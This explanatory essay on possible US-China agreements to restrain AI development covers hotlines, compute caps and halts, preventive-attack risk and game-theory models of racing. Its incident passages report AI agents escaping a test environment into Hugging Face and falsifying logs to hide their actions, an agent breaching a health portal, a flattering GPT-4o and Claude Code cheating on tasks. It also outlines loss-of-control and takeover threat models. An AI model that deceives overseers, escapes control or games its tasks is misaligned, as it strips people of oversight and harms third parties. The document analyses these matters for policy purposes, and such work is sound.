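# Agreements between rival powers to restrain dangerous AI development, and why security officials rarely discuss them

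## What kinds of restraint could rival powers agree on?

A restraint agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between states that limits which AI they develop, how fast, or at what scale. The idea comes from arms control, in which enemies who still distrust each other accept limits on weapons that both fear. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI. Their milder arrangements, such as a promise about nuclear weapons and a plan for a hotline, don't limit what either side builds. An early public call for stronger restraint came in March 2023, when more than a thousand AI researchers and industry leaders signed an open letter asking for a pause in training advanced systems while developers worked out common safety measures. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, link the letter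 to the fear of an arms race in which governments and companies skimp on safety.

### The technology and the two countries that lead it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically or militarily important mental work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, but *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) says most include human-level performance across a broad range of tasks and some ability to act without supervision. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

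The second term, superintelligence, is ambiguous in American official usage. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". The order gives SI the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains. An American official who announces talks on superintelligence may therefore mean any kind of AI, including today's chatbots.

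An AI model is a vast set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by passing text, code and images through it while a program adjusts the numbers to improve the output. This takes an enormous amount of multiplication and addition, which for the largest models occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the computing power, mostly from such chips, used to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit but notes that it ignores memory and software, which also affect what a chip can do. The chips used for training can also run the finished model for customers, which complicates any rule aimed only at training.

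Compute is also the easiest way to see why the United States and China matter most here. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its data collection *Geopolitics of AI* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, and the Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei.

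China lacks chips more than it lacks buildings or electricity. It has about 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity against 56 in the United States, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). But the United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main domestic supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Both countries depend on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

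The United States leads China by less in models than in chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has roughly sixteen times as much training compute and that the best Chinese models lag by about six and a half months, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute credits distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, with much of China's success in keeping up. With a gap this short, neither government can dismiss the other as a competitor.

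The United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that DeepSeek and Alibaba talked about AGI, but that Chinese policymakers cared more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. If he is right, a limit on the very largest training runs would hinder Beijing less than Washington, at least for now.

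### From a hotline to a halt

Two real data centres make the possible agreements easier to compare. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and has 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Suppose that an American company gives the whole of the Memphis site to one training run, and a Chinese company does the same at Horinger. (This simplifies. Operators can split a site among many users and jobs, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns.)

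The mildest option for the two governments is a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The usual example is an incident hotline. If the Memphis model escaped its test environment and spread into hospital networks in several countries, including China, Washington would call Beijing, explain what had happened, and deny that it was an attack. It would give up some secrecy and lose some face, but training could continue. Failing to call would violate the agreement, but the violation would be hard to prove because the government might not have known about the escape. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites this smaller accident as a reason for the two countries to keep talking.

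A use limit goes further, restricting what states may do with AI but not its development. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, which Camp and Bachman rate as the most significant result of the official contacts up to that point. Under such a rule, both training runs would finish on schedule. Each government would give up one use of its model, possibly a valuable one if it believes that faster launch decisions would protect its arsenal. A breach would occur when somebody connected the finished model to a launch system, far from Memphis or Horinger, and satellites would not detect it.

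Rival governments could agree to shared safety tests in a loose or a tight form. In the loose form, they exchange methods for testing whether a new model can, for instance, help design a virus or break into a power grid. In the tight form, neither government lets a company release a model that fails, which delays releases and perhaps blocks some products entirely. Even the loose form can give a rival useful know-how. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that a test that measures skill at cyberattack can also be used to train that skill, and a more controllable model is more tempting to put into military systems. RAND recommends favouring topics such as incident reporting and "red lines", meaning thresholds at which a model's abilities or behaviour call for greater concern. Cheating on shared tests would be hard to catch. The company at Horinger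 could submit a tamer model than the one it deploys, or train its model on the American test questions until it passes.

None of this touches the training runs. The stricter agreements do.

One kind of restraint is an agreement to go slower, for example by requiring a wait between large training runs or limiting how fast sites may grow. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it would grow nearly elevenfold in two years, while a limit of one doubling a year would hold it to fourfold. Both sides would give up time, along with the leader's chance to pull away quickly and the follower's chance to catch up quickly. It would be a violation to start a run in Memphis before the wait is over, disguised as maintenance or customer service, or to fill a new hall at Horinger with chips ahead of schedule.

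People who worry about the rivalry disagree about whether a slower pace would calm it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments misjudge each other's progress. On that view, a slowdown could prolong the most dangerous period. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, blames the speed of development because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security.

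A cap on training compute limits the size of any single run, so while it lasts, the countries that accept it give up every model that would need more. Under a cap of 10²⁷ operations, a run at Horinger, whose chips can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second at their peak, would reach the limit after about ten weeks. Colossus 2, with nearly fourteen times the compute, would reach it in a little over five days. (Real runs fall short of peak speed and would take longer at both sites.) The same cap would therefore idle far more American capacity than Chinese, and the United States would sacrifice more by accepting it. The obvious way to violate the cap is to continue a run past the limit. A subtler way is to divide the training among several sites and declare each part as a separate, lawful job.

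A cap on compute would also limit ability only imperfectly. Stanford HAI describes how OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost ninety times fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), purely because its developers pruned, deduplicated and carefully selected the training data. If negotiators set a cap in 2027, they would have to lower it later to keep capabilities from rising, and each reduction would require a new negotiation.

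The strictest agreement is a halt, which stops work towards more capable AI until the parties have met agreed conditions, such as finding a reliable way to control it. Campaigners and researchers have already drafted treaties of this kind. A halt would end the training runs in Memphis and Horinger. Each country would forgo whatever the next models would have brought in medicine, industry or weapons, and the country that is behind would accept staying behind while the halt lasted. Any large training run for a stronger model, anywhere, would be a breach. But both sites could lawfully keep serving existing models, so activity there would not prove a breach. A strict halt might also cover research into more efficient training methods, which needs far fewer chips and is much harder to detect.

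The order from hotline to halt is only a rough ranking by strictness. A cap set far above anything either country plans to build restrains neither, and a severe slowdown can be more restrictive than a lenient cap. All of these agreements need some verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply, but failing to detect a breach does more harm under stricter agreements. A government that doesn't learn of an unreported accident misses a warning, while one that doesn't detect a breach of a halt could lose the lead to its rival.

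### Restraint and denial

In a restraint agreement, as the term is used here, each state limits its own AI development in return for the other doing the same. Export controls slow AI development in one country, but they do not meet this definition because the state imposing them withholds technology without the other's consent and continues its own development.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 shows the difference. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that rents Chinese companies more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute, which is a very small cluster. It does not affect the run in Memphis. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* measures the rule's success in months of Chinese delay. It estimates that, by the end of 2028, China would reach a given level of frontier compute a bit more than a month later for every ten percentage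 points of its rented compute that the rule actually stops.

A cap can be one-sided too. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed holding China's total AI compute to 10% of American capacity, as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports. China has not agreed to this cap, and its compute is already about 14% of America's, based on Epoch AI's figures. A Chinese firm that smuggles Nvidia chips therefore breaks American law, but not a promise made by Beijing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* does, however, list the link between AI talks and chip controls among the questions still to be settled in negotiations.

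### The security dilemma

Denying chips to a rival is a good example of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so both arm even if neither wants a fight. Washington withholds chips because it fears Chinese military AI. Beijing responds by subsidising its own chips and building faster, which Washington takes as proof that it was right.

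AI makes the problem worse because it has both civilian and military uses. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will grow to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027. Its users are Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which sells a programming tool, and the motive for the expansion may be wholly commercial. A Chinese planner looking at a satellite image of the cooling equipment cannot tell whether it is. An American planner looking at Horinger has the same difficulty, and must also consider an unconfirmed report, noted by Epoch AI, that the campus could eventually have fifty buildings.

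For the purposes of these agreements, AI is destabilising when it makes a state fear sudden defeat, loss of control or attack. A state may fear defeat because its rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it, and the damage may cross borders. A state that expects to fall hopelessly behind may also consider a preventive attack, using force, sabotage or cyberattack to stop its rival from becoming stronger. The leading state therefore has reason to fear attack because of its lead.

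It is unclear how well founded the fear of defeat is. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could not rehearse the strike and the defender has decoys, hidden forces and other means of delivery. Karl Mueller's argument in the same volume implies that this difficulty may not prevent a war. Leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a mistaken belief that a rival is close to a disarming strike could start a war as surely as a correct one.

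A hotline can deal with some of this by letting a government explain that a runaway program was an accident. It does little to reassure a government that fears the next training run in Memphis, or the one after it, will produce something it cannot counter. Only slowing, capping or halting development would directly address the source of that fear.

Yet officials mostly discuss the other measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, previewing talks with China in November 2026, spoke of a direct channel for serious incidents, an exchange of testing practices and human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, has urged both countries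 to "check brakes before setting off", which the newsletter AI Safety in China interprets as leaving room for a wider range of safety issues. The phrase could cover many measures, but Xie did not say how fast AI development should go. It is puzzling that two governments that each worry about what the other might build so seldom discuss limits on development, and talk instead about accidents, tests and uses.

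## Why would rival powers want to restrain AI?

A government does not have to trust its rival, or wish it well, to want a limit on AI. The main argument for restraint appeals only to self-interest, and it has these premises:

- The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- Governments understand this, and they value their own survival above everything else.
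- A state that expects to lose the race therefore has reason to attack before the race ends.
- The winner would have to live with a system stronger than any army, which could escape its control or put a few people at home in charge of everyone else.
- Racing makes these dangers worse, and holding back makes them smaller.

If all of this is true, both states are better off when neither races. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. The title refers to a 2024 proposal for a new Manhattan Project to build AGI, made by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

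Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, that superintelligence is possible and would be decisive. They ask what else would follow if those beliefs were true, without trying to prove them. The argument is therefore awkward for people committed to a race, but others can easily ignore it. As Katzke and Futerman observe, most American politicians want a general technological lead over China, which does not require racing to build superintelligence. An official with that aim can reject the argument's first premise.

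### The Manhattan Trap

The first danger is war. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other largely because the victim could still destroy the attacker's cities. Superintelligence might remove that threat. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, describes one way this could happen, a cyberattack beyond human skill that disables the victim's nuclear forces. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It might launch a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, betting that Washington would not respond with full force. It would have to do so before the system worked.

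Katzke and Futerman find only three situations in which a state could race without a serious risk of such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the state would not need to hurry. It might keep the project secret, but rivals can monitor electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning the race.

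That last situation is probably the present one. The gap between the two countries' best models is short, and the American broadcaster VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chip controls could therefore work too well, because convincing Beijing that it had lost for good would strengthen its motive for an attack. But a close race is also dangerous, because a leader with a rival just behind has no time to spare for safety.

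Theft presents the leader with a similar dilemma. If spies can steal its model, the rival keeps up and the leader has paid for both projects. Security good enough to stop them may lead the rival to use force instead. It would probably also concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive should rate the risk higher than other people do. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's, so losing control of it would do enormous damage. To be decisive, it would also have to outclass every other advanced AI system at the time. That implies a very sudden jump in ability, perhaps because AI systems had taken over AI research. Methods of control that worked on weaker models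 might then fail, with little time to invent new ones.

A state that avoided both war and loss of control could still damage itself by building superintelligence. Whoever ran the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, could overpower the rest of the country, and Congress and the courts would have no way to enforce their decisions against them. A race makes this more likely because the work has to be quick and secret, which leaves the public out. This part of the argument is speculative, and it gives Washington more reason for restraint than it gives Beijing. Chinese leaders already face few checks and may not object to having more power, although they could still fear that a company or faction would get hold of the system first.

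### How a race could lead to an attack

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes what a preventive attack on AI might involve. The attacker could target data centres, chip factories, laboratories or the power supply. It could also corrupt the models, or threaten, bribe or kill people, from researchers to investors. Its methods could include long-range missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and psychological warfare. States have used or considered nearly all of these against other countries' nuclear programmes, and Russia, Ukraine and Israel have used many of them in recent conflicts.

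A missile strike on the Memphis data centre would be an open act of war, and American sensors would identify the attacker. Malicious code that quietly spoiled the training run there might be mistaken for bad luck. The threat of retaliation deters a missile strike much better than it deters sabotage by code, because a state that expects to stay hidden does not expect to be punished. But an attack small enough to hide may not delay the project for long.

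Mueller thinks an AI race would cause a war only if it made a government want to use force and the government then decided that force was worth the risk. Many governments have had a motive to use force over the past eighty years, but few have started wars with other states. Some governments that do start wars are desperate. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders disliked the alternative even more, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders reasoning the same way if they faced certain defeat in the race to AGI.

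A government compares an attack today with what it expects to happen if it waits, so Mueller holds that leaders' beliefs matter more than the real state of the technology. Nobody can test the military value of AGI before it exists, and outsiders have trouble telling how close a rival is to building it. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike help only if leaders share them. Mueller therefore advises the United States not to oversell the technology. He concedes that the government has little control over this, since companies have a strong incentive to make big promises to investors.

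Beliefs can also change quickly, including through warnings about AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a RAND paper's finding that preventive attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since keeping leaders ignorant sounds crazy but informing them could make an attack more likely. The same worry applies to the Manhattan Trap, because a government that accepted the danger but doubted its rival's good faith might plan a strike instead of a treaty.

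Researchers disagree about how likely rivals are to attack each other over AI. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. That is weak evidence, because the players did not face the consequences of a real war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge war to be unlikely. They also think a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, the danger may come from the state that builds AGI first, which could strike a rival's project just before it caught up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), by contrast, expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and propose a system of deterrence based on that expectation.

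A RAND researcher raises practical objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. These are strong objections to a bombing campaign but weaker ones to sabotaging a single leading project, particularly if the need for security had concentrated it at one or two sites.

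Instead of limiting AI development, the leading country could promise not to abuse the power it gains. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could credibly commit not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. A penalty that looks large today, such as a damaged reputation or forfeited money, may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. And the people who make the promise may change their minds or leave office. A limit on development avoids both obstacles because the leading country never gets the power it would have to promise not to abuse. Patell and Guest still think a promise could help in practice, because a rival that already doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether America would exploit one, may need only a little reassurance.

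### Accidents and cut corners

So far the argument depends on superintelligence, which does not exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put more weight on the number of things that could go wrong along the way. They describe five, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI with the wrong goals seizes power.
- Somebody uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
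- A state starts a preventive war.
- A series of AI disruptions weakens society until it collapses.
- People hand over so many decisions to AI, under competitive pressure, that they can no longer take them back.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI act as its developers and users intend, would solve only the problem of AI having the wrong goals. The other problems need laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which take time and public discussion, and a race to develop AI leaves less of both.

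People who favour racing reply that faster AI progress should also speed up safety research, because safety researchers learn most from the most powerful models and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum counter that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a stronger and more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety work also consists of warnings, and a test that reveals a dangerous ability is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

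Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the nuclear danger in the most detail. Autonomous drones could destroy command posts or missiles before a country had time to respond. AI could find the submarines that a country relies on for retaliation, and even a false impression that a rival had found them might lead the country to keep its forces ready to launch almost immediately. AI advice might also leave commanders less time to think, and a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in language models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI could instead make such decisions more reliable. A limit on use would address bad advice and hasty launches, but it would not stop the search for submarines, which any sufficiently capable general model could assist.

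In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had written policies in 2025 that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor did. Outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Companies also released products with faults that were known or easy to discover. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code sometimes cheated on problems it was supposed to solve.

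Security at the leading AI companies was also poor. RAND specialists thought the companies were years away from reliable protection against the most capable state hackers, but the companies expected to have extremely capable systems within months or years. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and a Chinese citizen reportedly stole trade secrets from Google.

Brundage grants that better-organised testing explains part of the shorter schedules. A more serious limitation is that his examples come from companies competing for customers, mostly within one country. A treaty between the United States and China would not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from competing. But it could make it easier for both governments to impose the same rules on their own companies, which could no longer argue that caution would hand the lead to a foreign rival.

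Brundage expects four kinds of crisis if the competition continues unchecked. In a "flash war", automated military systems would react to each other faster than people could intervene. A state might attack a rival to stop its AI. Terrorists or criminals might use AI for a biological or cyber attack. And people might lose control of an advanced system.

A small version of that last crisis happened in 2026. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, an intrusion into Hugging Face during a safety exercise involved nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models, and the agents falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely reason to use the incident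 channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in late September.

The incidents are good evidence that a leading developer can temporarily lose control of its systems, that the systems may try to conceal this, and that the damage can cross borders, but they don't offer much evidence that a system could escape for good. It is also unclear whether competition caused them. Bessent put "uncontrollable agents" on the list of dangers to discuss with China, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, but he blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said of the laboratories, "They can slow down anytime they want to." But if Brundage is right about the pressure on them, no laboratory can easily slow down while its competitors keep going.

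### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps rejects the premise that racing makes things worse. She fears a long, uncertain approach to AGI more than a quick one. In her chapter of a volume written with colleagues, she explains that AI progress lies in code, data and private computer clusters, so governments cannot count it as they count missiles, and they assume the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and they went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster approach to AGI would shorten the time governments spend guessing at each other's progress. Kreps also expects AGI to help in a crisis, for example by simulating how an opponent would interpret a blockade.

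Her worry has some support in official policy. Bessent said the November talks with China were partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported.

But Kreps's argument depends on the race being visible as well as fast. She assumes that governments can see roughly how well rival models perform and how much compute their developers use. She admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. Racing would make this problem worse because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, competitors in a race have every reason to hide their research. An agreement with inspections could let governments see each other's progress without racing. Kreps's objection is much stronger against a slowdown that nobody can check, in which two governments spend a decade suspecting each other of hidden projects.

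The length of the wait also matters. Kreps put full AGI fifteen to thirty years away. Brundage, in the same volume, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and governments gain little by hurrying through it.

### What if some of the premises are wrong?

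Some people doubt that anyone will lose control of advanced AI. Mueller, for instance, thinks that, at least in the near term, AI is unlikely to take over weapons on a large scale and start a war by itself, and that such an outcome is avoidable. The case for restraint can hold even if the doubters are right. A superintelligence that obeys a rival government is at least as frightening to that government's enemies as one that obeys nobody, and the risks of preventive attack and concentrated power remain. The case would be weaker, though, because the fear of accidents is what gives each country a direct interest in the other's safety. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once a model of the race includes accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment.

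Gradual progress would be a bigger problem for this argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a state at level 30 of AI capability, which could dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29. A trailing state could stay close by distilling the leader's models or stealing them, and in 2025 AI companies' defences generally rated only two or three on a five-level security scale. The trailing state would then never have to choose between attacking the leader and submitting to it. Katzke and Futerman accept that if progress is gradual, other states could probably keep up and no state would gain a decisive advantage.

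If AI would not give any country a decisive advantage over its rivals, and leaders do not believe it would, then rival powers lose most of their motive for preventive attack and most of their reason to race. They would therefore give up less by restraining AI development. But the remaining dangers, such as accidents, terrorism and nuclear instability, are much better reasons for safety standards, and perhaps a slower pace, than for a halt.

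Rival governments would have reason to restrain AI even if both were too cautious to attack each other. Each would still have reason to fear losing control of its own AI, or losing its political system to the people who run that AI. A country could in principle avoid these self-inflicted harms by slowing down alone, but it may not dare to while its rival continues. An agreement that both will slow down would help.

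However, states can agree that a race is dangerous without supporting limits on development. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that an all-out race would seriously endanger the United States, and that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives it. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient, which should deter attacks without interrupting technological progress. This addresses the fear of attack far better than the fear of accidents.

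Restraint makes sense only if it reduces at least one serious danger and the rival is also willing to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think rivals are more likely to be willing than supporters of racing assume. In 2025 they saw relatively little government money in cutting-edge AI, talent moving freely between leading laboratories and countries, and no good evidence that China was racing to AGI. Chan's later testimony about Chinese priorities is consistent with their view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that an American push to build AGI first could provoke the race that its supporters believe has already begun. But they decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

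## When does restraint pay, and when does racing?

In the simplest models of an AI race, a state that is certain its rival will race should race too. If it isn't certain, game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how sure it must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice. That threshold depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, and game theory can't supply those numbers.

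### Two states, two speeds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two states that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. They can develop AI at a baseline pace, or at an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. Four numbers decide the rest:

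- A is the value of AGI to the state that builds it first.
- B is its value to the other state, which can still adopt the technology later.
- x is the chance that a state at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost of haste, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. Both states pay it if either one accelerates.

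Nobody knows the real values, but suppose for illustration that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. If both states keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of getting 100 or 20, which averages 60. If only one accelerates, it wins 80% of the time, so its average rises to 84 and its rival's falls to 36, minus c for each. If both accelerate, the odds are even again and each averages 60 minus c.

Accelerating therefore improves a state's average by 24, before counting the cost of haste. Call this gain g. It is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing:

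g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.3 × 80 = 24

Everything now depends on whether c is smaller or larger than 24.

| | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 74 for it, 26 for its rival | 54 for it, 6 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, a state does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if the rival accelerates. So both accelerate and end up with 50, although both could have had 60 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back is worth little unless breaking it has consequences.

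When c is 30, a state whose rival holds back has no reason to cheat, because cheating would lower its payoff from 60 to 54. But if the rival accelerates, holding back yields only 6, while racing yields 30. This is a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. The states can therefore end up racing even though both prefer mutual restraint.

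### How sure does a state need to be?

Abraham and colleagues don't calculate how confident a state must be in its rival before restraint makes sense, but the answer follows from their payoffs. Holding back always costs a state g, because it gives up the better odds whatever the rival does. In return the state avoids c, but only if the rival holds back as well. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint pays when q × c is at least g, or:

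q ≥ g/c

With g at 24 and c at 30, the state must be at least 80% sure that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself. At 80%, both choices average 49.2. A government that is only 75% sure should accelerate, even though it would prefer mutual restraint and may believe that its rival would too. If the rival suspects that this government is wavering, the rival's confidence also drops, so doubt on one side can start a race that neither wanted. This is why inspections and other compliance checks matter even between governments that both want restraint.

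An agreement can also lower the confidence it requires. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on proposed controls built into AI chips, argues that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. In the RAND model, that means raising x. Suppose that under an agreement any cheat would need months to rebuild, so the state it betrayed would win 40% of the time instead of 20%. Then g would fall from 24 to 8. With c at 30, the necessary confidence would drop from 80% to 27%. With c at 10, the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game.

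Katzke and Futerman think a state needs little confidence that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. They call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", which is another name for this kind of coordination game. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1, while a side that races alone gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table swaps the last two payoffs, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back. They conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

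The 11% comes from payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose, and their main premise doesn't clearly support such a low number. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, racing becomes more dangerous, but winning also becomes more valuable. Multiplying both the prize and the danger in the RAND example by ten leaves the required confidence at 80%. It falls to 11% only if the danger grows much faster than the prize. That is possible, since a state could lose everything if it lost control of a superintelligence, but it could also lose everything by losing the race.

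Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that races despite knowing the risk. It believes that its own project has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers Chinese dominance just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse the decision without changing the government's values.

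Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they expect cooperation and deterrence to reduce the remaining dangers. On this view, diplomacy partly determines the payoffs.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how hostile the two are. Any state that pauses alone then becomes less secure, so both race and cut alignment work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one. That may describe how some governments think, but it amounts to setting c at zero, and then no state would ever choose restraint. The two camps disagree mostly about how large c is compared with g, which can't be settled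 mathematically.

### The threat of a future race

Governments choose between restraint and racing repeatedly, which can allow cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that cheats today loses the other's restraint tomorrow. Cooperation fails if both states know which round will be the last. Neither can later punish the other for cheating in that round, so both cheat. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

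AGI would also end the game, but at an unknown time, so Abraham and colleagues give it a fixed chance of arriving in each round. One strategy they examine is the "grim trigger", in which both states keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

This example uses the prisoner's dilemma above, with g at 24 and c at 10, and ignores any profits from AI before AGI. A state that cheats gets better odds only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it is certain to suffer the loss from haste, because both states will be accelerating from then on. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if 24 times the chance of AGI arriving in that round is more than 10, which means a chance above about 42%.

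A round is the time a state takes to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in any given year, the threat works when the response takes one year but fails when it takes two, because the chance that AGI comes first rises to 51%. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma therefore weakens as AGI seems nearer, which is when governments would most want it to hold.

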